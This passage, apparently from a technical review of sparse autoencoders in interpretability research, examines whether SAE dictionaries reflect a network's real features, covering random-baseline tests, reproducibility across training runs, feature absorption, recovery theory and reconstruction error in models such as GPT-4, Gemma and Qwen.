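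In another example, an activation space represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers use colour and shape separately. A dictionary with one direction for each of the four objects needs one active latent per input, while a dictionary with one direction for each colour and each shape needs two. A method that rewards sparsity will therefore choose the four-object dictionary, even though no later layer uses its directions.

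SAEs do not always combine features in this way. Suppose there are two groups of features, with five active in each. Using a latent for each pair takes 25 active latents, while describing the groups separately takes 10, so the separate description is now sparser. It still might not be the description the model uses, because that depends on how later layers use the activations, not just on the activations themselves.

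Readers of the post raised two main objections. The first was that researchers can test a direction by changing it and watching the output. This shows whether the direction has an effect, but a direction close to the one the model uses would also have an effect. The second was that a dictionary of recognisable concepts is valuable even if the model groups them differently. That seems right if the aim is to detect whether a concept is present. It is less convincing if the aim is to explain the computation, since the individual neurons also contain all the information and the hard part is finding the grouping the model uses. Those defending the post agreed that they had no conclusive argument. The post's hypothetical examples show how a dictionary could mislead, but not how often it does.

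### A thousand animals and fifty attributes

Lucius Bushnaq, who works on methods for decomposing weights, gave an example in which no dictionary matches the model's features. A language model represents 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional space, each with its own direction. Fifty attributes, such as size and furriness, also have directions in this space, and every animal's direction is a weighted sum of the attribute directions. Some circuits read the animals, for uses such as recalling a fact about elephants, and others read the attributes, for uses such as inferring that a furry animal in the room might be a problem for people with allergies. Each circuit gets the value it needs by projecting h onto a single direction, with a little interference.

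Suppose that the input mentions an elephant and nothing else is active. Then there are two ways to write the activation vector:

h = w_elephant

h = b₁v₁ + b₂v₂ + … + b₅₀v₅₀,

where v₁ to v₅₀ are the attribute directions and the b's are an elephant's attributes. The elephant circuit reads the value 1 and the attribute circuits read the b's. A dictionary with all 1,050 directions can't use these values as its strengths, because the two expressions add up to 2h. Halving every strength fixes the sum, but then none of the strengths is the value that a circuit reads. The elephant circuit would get half of its input from the elephant latent and the other half from the 50 attribute latents combined. A diagram of the network would show 51 connections into a circuit that really reads one number.

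If the dictionary contains only the animals or only the attributes, the wiring of simple circuits still looks dense. A method that rewards sparsity will favour the animals, because a single latent then describes the elephant. But a circuit that reads size then needs small connections from all 1,000 animals. With only the attributes, the elephant circuit needs 50 connections.

In the discussion of the example, one reader objected that the attributes are the real features. The reader argued that a model that builds every animal out of attributes has no separate concept of an elephant, and could not tell an elephant from a rabbit with the same attributes. Bushnaq accepted that the animals have no content beyond their attributes, but replied that certain combinations are still special because circuits read them. Everything a network does can also be described in terms of its neurons, and that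 description is hard to understand for the same reason. The model could still represent a tiny elephant by adding the "tiny" direction to the elephant's, but this would cause interference of about 1/√50, or 0.14. Bushnaq expected much the same problem if the animals also had 50 dimensions for labels of their own, though he had not checked this.

Another reader suggested mixing the two sets, so that an unusually cute rabbit would be "rabbit" plus a small amount of "cute". This description is sparse, with two of 1,050 latents active. But the circuit that reads cuteness receives the cuteness of an ordinary rabbit plus the extra amount, so the strength of the "cute" latent still differs from the value the circuit reads.

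The example shows that a model can have features that are all linearly readable but whose values are not the strengths in any dictionary. It does not show that trained models have such features. Bushnaq guessed that the situation is common, because there is little reason for different circuits to share one dictionary. He proposed working in the opposite order, first decomposing the weights into simple circuits and then taking the features to be whatever directions those circuits read and write.

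### Why a sparse equivalent always exists

Some larger sparse network computes the same function as the trained one, and a defender of the imitation view might cite this in reply. But the same is true of almost any function a computer can evaluate in reasonable time, so we learn very little about trained networks from it.

Poggio proves a general version. Suppose that a program computes a function to a given precision, in a number of steps that grows only as a power of the number of bits. The proof then has three parts:

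1. Model the program as a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. At each step, a cell of the tape depends on only a few symbols and on the machine's current state.
2. Write out all the steps as a circuit of logic gates. Each gate needs at most three inputs, and the number of gates also grows only as a power of the number of bits.
3. Replace each gate with a small neural network of fixed size.

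In the resulting network, every part depends on at most three others. Poggio calls a function compositionally sparse if it can be described this way. A trained network is a program that runs in reasonable time, so it can be described this way too, whatever its features are like.

Sparse wiring alone does not make a network easier to understand. Each output of the dense layer above is a sum of 10,000 products, which a computer can add two at a time, using 9,999 additions in 14 rounds. Written this way, the layer becomes a network of about 200 million simple operations, each with at most two inputs. Its wiring is extremely sparse, but the new units are partial sums, which are no easier to understand than the original layer.

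The imitation view therefore requires a larger sparse equivalent that also has the features as its neurons and about as many layers as the original. The number of layers matters because sparse wiring can require extra depth, as the 14 rounds of addition show. Removing depth can mean needing far more neurons. Poggio cites a proof by Eldan and Shamir that a small network of depth three can represent certain functions that a network of depth two can approximate only with exponentially many neurons.

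Elbrächter and Petersen (2026) compare adding functions together with composing them in *Compositional Approximation Can Strictly Outperform Superpositional Approximation*. They approximate every function in a given class with a budget of M, using either a sum of at most M functions from a fixed dictionary, each multiplied by a number, or a neural network with at most M nonzero weights and biases. The worst error in the class falls as 1/M^γ, and they compare the rate γ for the two methods.

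Their classes consist of zigzag functions. To make one, divide the interval from 0 to 1 into m slots, put a tent-shaped peak in about m^α of them, and compose r functions of this kind. Each composition copies one pattern into the peaks of another, so a network with few weights can produce very fine detail. But the class contains an enormous number of almost perpendicular functions, and any one dictionary function can resemble only a few of them. Elbrächter and Petersen prove that

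network rate ≥ μ/α

dictionary rate ≤ 1/2 + μ/(r(α − β)).

Here μ sets how quickly the functions shrink as m grows, and β, which is smaller than α, limits how many slots two functions share. For r = 100, μ = 10, α = 0.4 and β = 0.1, the network's rate is at least 25 and the dictionary's is at most 0.83. With μ = √r, the gap grows without limit as r increases.

The word "superpositional" in the title refers to any weighted sum of dictionary elements. Unlike "superposition" in the study of neural networks, it does not require a layer to store more features than it has dimensions. The elements are functions of the input, not directions in a layer. The main theorem covers only dictionaries in which no combination of elements comes close to cancelling out. Most SAEs have more directions than dimensions, so some combination of their directions always cancels exactly. Elbrächter and Petersen believe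 that the restriction is technical, but for now the theorem does not apply to SAE dictionaries. It does show that a function can take little computation when computed in stages and still have no short description as a sum.

### Testing for sparse wiring

Defenders of the imitation view have a good reply to the dense layer, which is that its weights are random. Training might favour features that each depend on only a few others, but experiments would need to test whether it does.

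In one such experiment, Farnik and colleagues computed the derivative of each output latent of an MLP layer with respect to each input latent, which measures how much a small change in the input latent affects the output latent. With 32 latents active on each side, at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 of these derivatives can be nonzero on one token. The trained model had a smaller share of large derivatives than a copy with its weights reset to random values. This held even for ordinary SAEs, whose training does not encourage sparse connections, although the difference there was fairly small.

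This is some evidence for the imitation view because it suggests that training makes the wiring sparser, but it is not yet evidence that the wiring is sparse. Farnik and colleagues point out that sparse connections imply that most derivatives are near zero, but most derivatives can be near zero even when the connections are not sparse, because a large change to a latent may have an effect that a small one does not. Their count also leaves out the inactive outputs, which accounted for nearly all of the 500,000 connections in the dense layer. A stricter test would keep only a few connections into each output latent and run the layer on new text. If the wiring is sparse, the active latents should keep their values and the inactive ones should stay at zero.

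## The view that the dictionary reflects the data or the fitting method

A dictionary may be sparse and readable without revealing anything that the network learned. Text consists of words and topics that each occur rarely, so almost any network that processes text might pick up some sparse structure from it. An SAE also has tens of thousands of latents and a training objective that rewards sparsity, so it might find readable directions in activations that have no sparse parts. Researchers have tested these explanations by randomising the transformer and by randomising the SAE.

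### SAEs on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies. In one copy, they replaced every weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. In another, they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for tokens at the input and output, and randomised everything else. They also used the original models as they were before training. As a control, they gave each occurrence of a token in the trained model a different random embedding.

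Their main SAEs were TopK SAEs, whose encoder keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero, so training needs no penalty on activity. They used k = 32, with 64 latents per dimension. To score readability, they sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had a language model describe each one from texts that activated it. The model then had to judge, using only the description, whether highlighted tokens in other texts had activated the latent. A score of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

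The random networks' readability scores were much closer to the trained network's than to the control's. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores of trained and random networks overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. Reconstruction scores showed broadly the same pattern. The result is weaker for small models. In the 70-million-parameter model, the random networks had relatively low readability scores. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference between trained and random one-layer transformers.

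A random network can do this well because it still gives similar vectors to different occurrences of the same token. A latent can then respond to a single word, and a description that names the word will predict the latent's activity almost perfectly. Heap and colleagues checked how many different tokens activated each latent, using the entropy of its activity over the vocabulary. In the trained models, the entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models, it tended to be lower and did not rise with depth. The readability score did not reflect this difference because a latent for one word and a latent for an abstract idea can both have accurate descriptions.

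A test with known answers separates the two cases much better. Shi and colleagues describe work by Karvonen and colleagues on transformers that predict chess moves, where the board position is known. Karvonen's team picked out latents that reliably indicated a property of the board and used them to reconstruct the position in new games. The best SAEs scored 0.85 on a trained transformer and 0.01 on a random one. A network has to combine many earlier moves to represent where a piece stands, but it can distinguish tokens without any training. So SAEs can recover something that training put there, but readable latents alone don't show that they have. The SAEs also missed part of it, since linear probes on the same activations scored 0.98.

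### Directions close to their random starting values

The opposite experiment keeps the trained transformer and restricts what the SAE can learn. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with layer 12 of Google's open model Gemma-2-2B (d = 2,304), using SAEs with n = 73,728 latents. In one version, they fixed all the dictionary directions at random values and trained only the encoder. In another, they let the directions move but kept each one's cosine with its starting value at 0.8 or more. In a third, they fixed the encoder's weights and trained the dictionary.

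The restricted SAEs, whose directions stayed near their starting values, scored almost as well as fully trained ones. Descriptions of their latents predicted activity with an accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAEs. To test causal editing, the researchers replaced selected latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", so that the model would place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and the trained ones 0.72. Even with fixed directions, the single best latent for a concept such as sentiment or programming language identified it with an accuracy of 0.70, the same as in a fully trained SAE.

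Part of the explanation is the size of the dictionary. In 2,304 dimensions, the inner products of a unit-length noise vector with random directions have a standard deviation of 1/48. Among 73,728 random directions, the 160 with the largest inner products average about three times that. The sum of these 160 directions, weighted by their inner products and suitably scaled, accounts for about 41% of the squared length of the noise. A fixed dictionary can therefore rebuild a good part of almost any vector if the encoder selects directions well. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that their encoders learn to do this, though they do not claim to have confirmed it.

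"Close to random" also allows more learning than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value m can be

0.8m + 0.6u,

where u is any direction of length one perpendicular to m. Training can thus give a latent a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any direction it needs, while two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Fixing the directions completely removes this freedom, and the SAEs then did clearly worse on causal editing, with scores between 0.57 and 0.62. When the encoder was fixed instead, only about 30% of the latents had descriptions with an accuracy above 0.7.

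Other tests do distinguish trained directions from random ones. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues tried to change the model's answer on the giving task, also used by Cunningham and colleagues, by editing only a few latents. A dictionary fixed at its starting values did markedly worse than trained ones. Shi and colleagues also point out that in the concept test, the gap widened to between 3% and 7.9% of the trained score when the probe could use five latents instead of one. The causal-editing comparison is informative only for layer 12 of Gemma, because trained and restricted SAEs all scored close to 0.5 in the other layer and the other model that Korznikov and colleagues tried.

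Trained SAEs can also outperform simple baselines. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs scored higher than neurons and principal components on both concept detection and readability in the benchmark SAEBench. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found, after setting aside the single strongest direction, that SAEs with 64 active latents reconstructed activations better than 64 principal components did. These results are evidence against the claim that SAEs are no improvement on older methods. They are weaker evidence against Korznikov and colleagues' argument, because the best of 73,728 latents is more likely to be a lucky match than the best of 2,304 neurons. Comparing the latents with an equal number of random directions would be fairer. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not of SAEs as such.

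### Different dictionaries from the same activations

Two training runs on the same activations often produce different dictionaries, which one would not expect if a dictionary listed the network's features. Paulo and Belrose, whose result Delisle and Tan cite, trained SAEs on Llama-3-8B that differed only in random seed, and found that just 30% of the latents had a counterpart in the other run.

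Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often individual latents recur across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2. For every latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the runs, but few latents were close to that figure. Many recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none.

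The latents that rarely recurred were also less important. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and their descriptions more often mentioned word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to allow for the difference in frequency, but this still did much less harm to the reconstruction and to the language model's predictions than removing the stable ones.

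They explain the instability by proposing that a region of the activation space can be well defined even when no particular set of directions in it is. In the simplest example, the activations spread out evenly in a plane. Any pair of perpendicular axes describes the plane equally well, so different runs will produce different axes for the same plane. Consistent with this, the unstable directions filled fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and a classifier trained to recognise the unstable directions in one SAE worked almost as well on another.

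By the measure of Gerasimov and colleagues, the unstable directions filled 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500. Two random subspaces of that size overlap a great deal, because any direction has on average about 60% of its squared length inside such a subspace. Agreement between runs is therefore evidence of shared structure only to the extent that it exceeds this chance level.

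### One strong direction

In the middle layers of many language models, a few activations are extremely large at certain tokens. Early layers produce these massive activations, which cause later layers to attend to those tokens. As a result, the first principal component accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the layers that Delisle and Tan studied. They prove that an SAE can represent even this dominant direction perfectly in infinitely many ways.

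Let the activation vector be h = av, where v is the strong direction, with length one, and a is positive. Choose any direction u of length one perpendicular to v, and any angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees. Now define two dictionary directions,

m₁ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u

m₂ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u.

When we add them, the parts along u cancel, which leaves m₁ + m₂ = 2 cos θ · v. It follows that

h = (a / (2 cos θ)) (m₁ + m₂).

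The reconstruction is exact for every u and every θ. A ReLU encoder can compute the strengths, since both equal ReLU(v · h / (2 cos θ)). Adding the two opposite directions covers negative values of a. An SAE that allows at least two active latents therefore has infinitely many solutions with zero error.

Two of these solutions may have no latent in common. Suppose one run uses u and another uses u′, which is perpendicular to both u and v. Every direction in the first dictionary then has a cosine similarity of ±cos² θ with every direction in the second. When θ is 60 degrees, its magnitude is 1/4, far below the usual threshold of 0.7 for a match.

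The same construction explains why such latents can rank near the top when a researcher judges importance by removing latents one at a time. Removing both m₁ and m₂ removes the strong direction and gives a squared error of a². If only one is removed, the parts along u no longer cancel, and the squared error is a²/(4 cos² θ), which at 80 degrees is more than eight times the error from removing both.

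Delisle and Tan found this pattern in real models. In GPT-2, on average, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. This need not contradict Gerasimov and colleagues, who compared random samples of stable and unstable latents. The latents that jointly rebuild the strong direction make up only about 1% of the dictionary, and across the whole dictionary, more important latents are slightly more reproducible. In two Gemma models, where the strongest direction is less dominant, 87% and 92% of the top 50 latents recurred.

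The solutions differ in the total strength they use, so a penalty on total strength can remedy this problem. In the example, the total is a/cos θ, which is lowest when θ is zero and both latents point along v, so the penalty selects the right direction. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1%. Removing the strong direction before training and adding it back afterwards instead raised the share to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. This also prevents a misleading reconstruction score, since their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left a third of the variance outside the strong direction unexplained.

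Neither remedy makes the whole dictionary reproducible. Even with the strong direction removed, only 44% to 68% of all latents recurred. For some groups of latents, the subspace is more stable than the latents themselves. Delisle and Tan took the latents most aligned with the strong direction and measured how well the subspaces those latents span agreed across runs. In Qwen-2.5-7B the agreement was 0.36, compared with 0.04 for random subspaces of the same size. In GPT-2 it was 0.68, but random subspaces would give 0.59.

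### Absorption and splitting

A dictionary can also be wrong in the same way in every run, in which case reproducibility is no help. This can happen when one feature is a special case of another. Suppose a network has a feature for countries, with direction w, and a feature for France, with direction v. The two directions have length one and are perpendicular. A mention of France activates both features:

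other countries: h = w

France: h = w + v.

A dictionary with the directions w and v exactly reconstructs the activation for a mention of France, using two active latents with a total strength of 2. If we replace v with (w + v)/√2, the reconstruction is still exact but needs only one latent, with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. The second dictionary is sparser, so a method that rewards sparsity will favor it, although its latent for countries no longer activates on France. This is called feature absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed part of the general feature.

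An ordinary SAE's encoder can implement this. It can compute the strength of the country latent as ReLU((w − v) · h), which is 1 for other countries and 0 for France. It can compute the strength of the France latent as ReLU(√2 v · h). The direction of the country latent is still w, so a comparison of directions would count the feature as perfectly recovered, but someone who used the latent to monitor for countries would miss every mention of France.

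A latent can also match a feature's direction but stay inactive when the feature is present, for reasons unrelated to general and specific features. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* trained SAEs on a toy network that stored 22 features. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of these features had a matching latent that was never active when the feature was present, and in a degraded SAE, 17 did. One cause is that toy networks form pairs of features with opposite directions. If the comparison ignores signs, one latent matches both features in a pair, but its ReLU lets it activate for only one.

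Splitting occurs when a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several narrower ones. If every country in the example has its own feature, an SAE with enough latents can use one latent per country, each pointing along the sum of the general direction and the specific one. Each mention of a country then needs only one active latent, and the general latent is unnecessary. The number of latents representing countries therefore depends partly on n, which the researcher chooses. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a finding by Leask and colleagues that features change with dictionary size, so latents are not a fixed set of basic units.

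A latent for France is still useful for finding texts about France. But as in the example of the coloured squares and circles, the sparsest description of the activations may not be the one that later layers use.

Larger dictionaries make absorption worse for most SAEs. According to Shi and colleagues, absorption in SAEBench increased for every design except the Matryoshka SAE when dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. A Matryoshka SAE nests smaller dictionaries within the full one and trains each to rebuild the activations by itself. A small dictionary may have no room for a France latent, so its country latent has to respond to France as well. This helps with absorption, but Matryoshka SAEs did poorly in a recovery test with artificial data, described below.

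### When training recovers the true directions

On Conjecture's artificial data, an SAE reconstructed activations well with the wrong directions. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) analyses why this is possible when features are very rare. As in the toy model, the loss then depends mostly on inputs with a single active feature, and the paper approximates it by a weighted sum of the errors on those inputs. This sum is zero if and only if, for every feature i, the SAE returns wᵢ when its input is wᵢ. This condition does not require any latent to point along wᵢ.

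For example, let two features lie along the axes of a plane, and give the SAE the four diagonal directions (±1, ±1)/√2. Each feature direction is an exact sum of two diagonals, such as

(1, 0) = (1/√2) · (1, 1)/√2 + (1/√2) · (1, −1)/√2.

The error is zero, but the dictionary contains neither feature. Allowing only one active latent would rule out this solution. A penalty on total strength would also rule it out, because the total is 1 for the true direction and about 1.41 for the two diagonals.

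Tang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the loss when the dictionary consists of the true directions. The bound is small only if these directions hardly overlap. It is n²M² times the loss of an SAE that always outputs zero, where n is the number of features and M is the largest inner product between two feature directions. With 10,000 features and M = 0.1, this factor is a million, so the bound is almost uninformative for a layer with much superposition. An encoder that keeps only the largest latent does better, because it reconstructs each single feature without error.

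Training can also stop at a poor solution when a perfect one exists. In an example by Tang and colleagues, the two features are again (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the SAE has two latents, only one of which can be active at a time. Suppose the first latent responds to both features and outputs (1/2, 1/2), while the second is never active. The squared error is 1/2 for each feature and 1 in total. Changing the first latent cannot reduce this, since any single latent leaves a total error of at least 1. The second latent could remove the error by taking over one of the features, but it receives no training signal while it is inactive. Such solutions, which Tang and colleagues call spurious minima, explain why some latents respond to several unrelated features while others are dead, and why restarting dead latents, a common practical fix, can help. Tang and colleagues also propose tying some latents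 to directions already known to be features. This improved recovery in their experiments, but it requires knowing some of the features in advance.

Classical dictionary-learning theory does prove that the true directions are recoverable, under strict conditions. In one standard version, there are four:

1. Every activation vector is exactly a weighted sum of at most k feature directions, with no error.
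2. Any 2k of the feature directions are linearly independent, so that no vector has two such descriptions.
3. The data contain enough varied examples of every combination of k features.
4. The fitted dictionary has exactly n directions and rebuilds every example without error, using at most k of them at a time.

The fitted directions must then be the true ones, up to order and scale. The proof is short for k = 1. The activation vectors lie on n different lines through the origin, and each dictionary direction can cover only one line, so n directions can cover all the lines only if one direction lies along each.

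Real activations are far from meeting these conditions. Nobody knows n or k for a language model, and SAEs always leave some error. With 10,000 features and k = 20, there are about 4 × 10⁶¹ possible combinations of features, so no dataset could contain them all. Other versions of the theorem need far fewer examples but have other restrictions. For example, one by Spielman and colleagues assumes there are only as many features as dimensions. The theorem also concerns the best possible dictionary, but training might end in a spurious minimum.

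Korznikov and colleagues tested recovery on artificial data that nearly met the four conditions. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average, and gave each SAE the correct values of n and k. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine above 0.8 with it. When all features were equally frequent, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE, which fixes the number of active latents only on average over many inputs, recovered 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about 67% of the variance. They attribute the difference to the stricter limit in TopK, which leaves fewer alternative solutions.

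When some features were much rarer than others, as in text, recovery by the TopK SAE fell to 43%. BatchTopK, Matryoshka and a design with learned thresholds recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most frequent. Rare features add little to the reconstruction error, so an SAE can achieve a low error without learning them. Rare features are also the easiest for a layer to store in superposition, so SAEs may be least reliable for the features most important to the superposition hypothesis.

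## How well sparse dictionaries approximate real activations

Since 2023, researchers have measured how well dictionaries reconstruct language models' activation vectors from a few latents, regardless of what those latents mean. The fit is moderate for large models. In published results for Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemma 2 9B, dictionaries leave roughly a fifth to a third of the variance unexplained. Running GPT-4 on reconstructed activations lowers its performance about as much as cutting its training compute by 90%. Some of the reconstruction error also has structure that the dictionary model does not allow for.

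### The first measurements

Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, the latter of which has a 1,024-dimensional residual stream. In each run, they used 5 to 50 million activation vectors, collected by running the models on the Pile, a large public collection of text. Their dictionaries had between half and eight times as many latents as the residual stream had dimensions. One training run took less than an hour on a single graphics processor.

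Cunningham and colleagues set the number of active latents indirectly, through the penalty α. As they raised α, fewer latents were active and the unexplained variance rose smoothly, with no bend in the curve. If every activation vector were a sum of exactly 20 equally strong features, the unexplained variance should fall steeply until 20 latents were active and then level off. The researchers take the missing bend as some evidence that there is no single correct sparse decomposition, though features of very unequal strength would also smooth the curve.

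Replacing the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with their sparse dictionary reconstructions raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss increased by ln(40/25), or 0.47 nats per token. The model had been about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens, and the replacement increased that to 40.

GPT-4 wrote a description of each latent from five texts that strongly activated it. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the latent's strength on ten other texts, half of them strongly activating and half random. The latent's score, meant to show whether it had a single meaning, was the correlation between predicted and actual strengths. The first five latents in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, so some descriptions were poor. On average, latents still scored higher than the residual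 stream's axes, random directions and principal components, but the advantage shrank with depth and was minimal in the last layer. The clearest single case was a latent for apostrophes. Removing it mainly lowered the model's score for "s" as the next token.

Bricken and colleagues used far more data on a simpler model, training SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512 MLP neurons of their one-layer transformer. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents, and most of the analysis concerns one with 4,096. They considered a dictionary useful only if people can describe when each latent is active, its effect on the output fits that description, and the latents together account for much of what the layer contributes to the model's predictions. They concluded that the typical latent is interpretable and that the latents explain a non-trivial portion of the layer, but they found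 no single satisfactory measure of whether an SAE was working. They also avoided stronger sparse-coding algorithms, partly because those might recover features that the network itself cannot read, so a dictionary that reconstructs activations more accurately does not always give better evidence about the network.

### Scaling to GPT-4

In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and on models of the GPT-4 family. The largest had 16 million latents and was trained over 40 billion tokens on activations from a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. Without precautions, up to 90% of the latents in their test runs died. To prevent this, they initialized each latent's encoder and decoder weights in the same direction and added a loss that trains dead latents on the remaining error. With these changes, only 7% of the latents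 in the largest SAE were dead.

If C is the compute spent on the SAE, as a fraction of GPT-4's own training compute, the unexplained variance was close to

0.09 + 0.056/C^0.084.

By this formula, a hundredfold increase in C, from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵, lowers the unexplained variance from 31% to 24%. Halving the second term takes nearly 4,000 times as much compute. Larger models are also harder to fit. At k = 32, the bigger members of the GPT-4 family needed more latents than the smaller ones to reach the same error.

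The constant, 0.09, suggests that some error would remain however large the dictionary became. A second fit, for SAEs trained until they stopped improving, gives a constant of about 0.27/k^0.085, which is 0.20 for k = 32 and 0.18 for k = 128. Both constants are extrapolations, and they differ by a factor of about two, so neither is a reliable estimate. The limit also cannot be strict, because a dictionary with a latent near every possible vector would leave almost no error even at k = 1, though we would learn nothing about the network from it.

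Gao and colleagues suspect that activations contain some unstructured noise. To test how SAEs handle noise, they trained SAEs on random Gaussian vectors with 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2. The error fell roughly as 1/n^0.04, where n is the number of latents, compared with 1/n^0.26 for real GPT-2 activations. At these rates, halving the part of the error that depends on n takes about 14 times as many latents for GPT-2 and more than 30 million times as many for noise. This is good evidence that real activations have structure that a dictionary can use, but weaker evidence that the structure is sparse, because real activations also vary much more in some directions than in others. Noise with the same uneven variance would be a stricter comparison.

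The more specific a latent is, the harder it is to judge whether it has a single meaning. For example, a latent might be active only at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" can score well because it covers both phrases, even though it also covers many texts where the latent is inactive. Gao and colleagues tried explanations made of short token patterns, which are easy to check for both false matches and missed activations. They then ran GPT-2 with every latent set to the value its explanation predicted. In the best case, the model did better than a bigram model, which predicts each token from the one before it, but the patterns left most of the SAE's reconstruction unexplained. They also report that many latents, especially in GPT-4, are not yet adequately monosemantic.

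Single latents had fairly concentrated effects on GPT-2's output. By one measure, removing a latent affected 10% to 14% of next-token scores, while removing one axis of the residual stream affected about 60%. This measures how sparse the effects on predictions are, not how sparse the connections between layers are.

### Why a small error can cost so much

When the 16-million-latent SAE's reconstructions replaced GPT-4's activations, the loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same substitution scored 98.2% on a common measure that counts the original loss as 100% and the loss after setting the layer's activations to zero as 0%. Zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well on this measure. Suppose that the original loss is 2 nats and that zeroing raises it to 12. A score of 98.2% then means a loss of 2.18.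 If a tenfold increase in training compute lowers the loss by 0.18, a model trained with a tenth of the compute would also have a loss of 2.18.

Unexplained variance can mislead too, because later layers need not use directions in proportion to their variance. Let

h = 10av + bu,

where a and b are independent numbers with variance 1, and v and u are perpendicular directions of length one. A dictionary that omits u leaves only 1/101 of the variance unexplained, about 1%. If the next token depends on b alone, the reconstruction has lost everything that matters for the prediction.

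Shi and colleagues describe two findings that resemble this example. Braun and colleagues found that the direction with the highest variance at one site had no effect on the model's output after the first token. An ordinary SAE used 593 latents to represent this direction, while one trained to preserve the model's outputs used two. Gurnee and colleagues split the vectors for various concepts into a part chosen for its effect on the words the model produces and a remainder. The chosen part held only 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping in a second concept's chosen part put that concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped in its remainder. Their experiments used proprietary models, and Shi and colleagues know of no replication.

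In most layers of GPT-2, the activation vector at the first token of a text is more than ten times as long as the others, and SAEs reconstruct it with an unusually small relative error. Yet Gao and colleagues found that replacing activations with their reconstructions did more damage at this position than elsewhere. As with the massive activations described earlier, attention at later tokens relies on this vector, so a small relative error in it can affect the whole text.

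One remedy is to train the SAE to preserve the model's predictions as well as reconstruct its activations. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) did this for a few of its SAEs in a short final training stage that added a penalty for changes in the predicted probabilities. The objective still included the reconstruction error. Without it, an SAE might preserve the predictions by using directions that the original activations do not contain.

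### Dictionaries for newer models

*Gemma Scope 2* provides SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, and *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) does the same for seven Qwen models. The table lists them with earlier dictionaries. The figures for Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemma 2 come from Shi and colleagues. The figures for Gemma 4 come from the *Gemma-4-E2B SAE Atlas*, an individual's unreviewed upload. A dash marks a missing number.

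| Model | Layers | d | n | k | Unexplained variance, or loss after substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 2 | 512 | – | – | loss higher by 0.47 nats |
| GPT-4 | one, late | – | 16 million | – | loss of a model with 10% of the compute |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | one, middle | – | up to 34 million | – | at most 35% unexplained |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 | – | 131,072 | – | about 25% unexplained, from a fitted curve |
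| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | all | – | 16,000 or 256,000 | 10 or 100 | plotted as curves |
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | four per model | – | 16,000 to 1 million | 10, 50 or 150 | plotted as curves |
| Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3.5-2B | all | 2,048 | 32,768 | 50 or 100 | – |
| Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B | all | 4,096 | 65,536 | 50 or 100 | – |
| Qwen3.5-27B | all | 5,120 | 81,920 | 50 or 100 | – |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | all | 2,048 | 32,768 or 131,072 | 50 or 100 | – |
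| Gemma 4 E2B | 8 | 1,536 | 49,152 | 1,151 | 2.8% unexplained |

The Gemma 4 dictionary seems to fit best by far, but it uses three-quarters as many active latents as the layer has dimensions, so its low error is not evidence of sparsity. The Qwen dictionaries use at most 5% as many active latents as dimensions.

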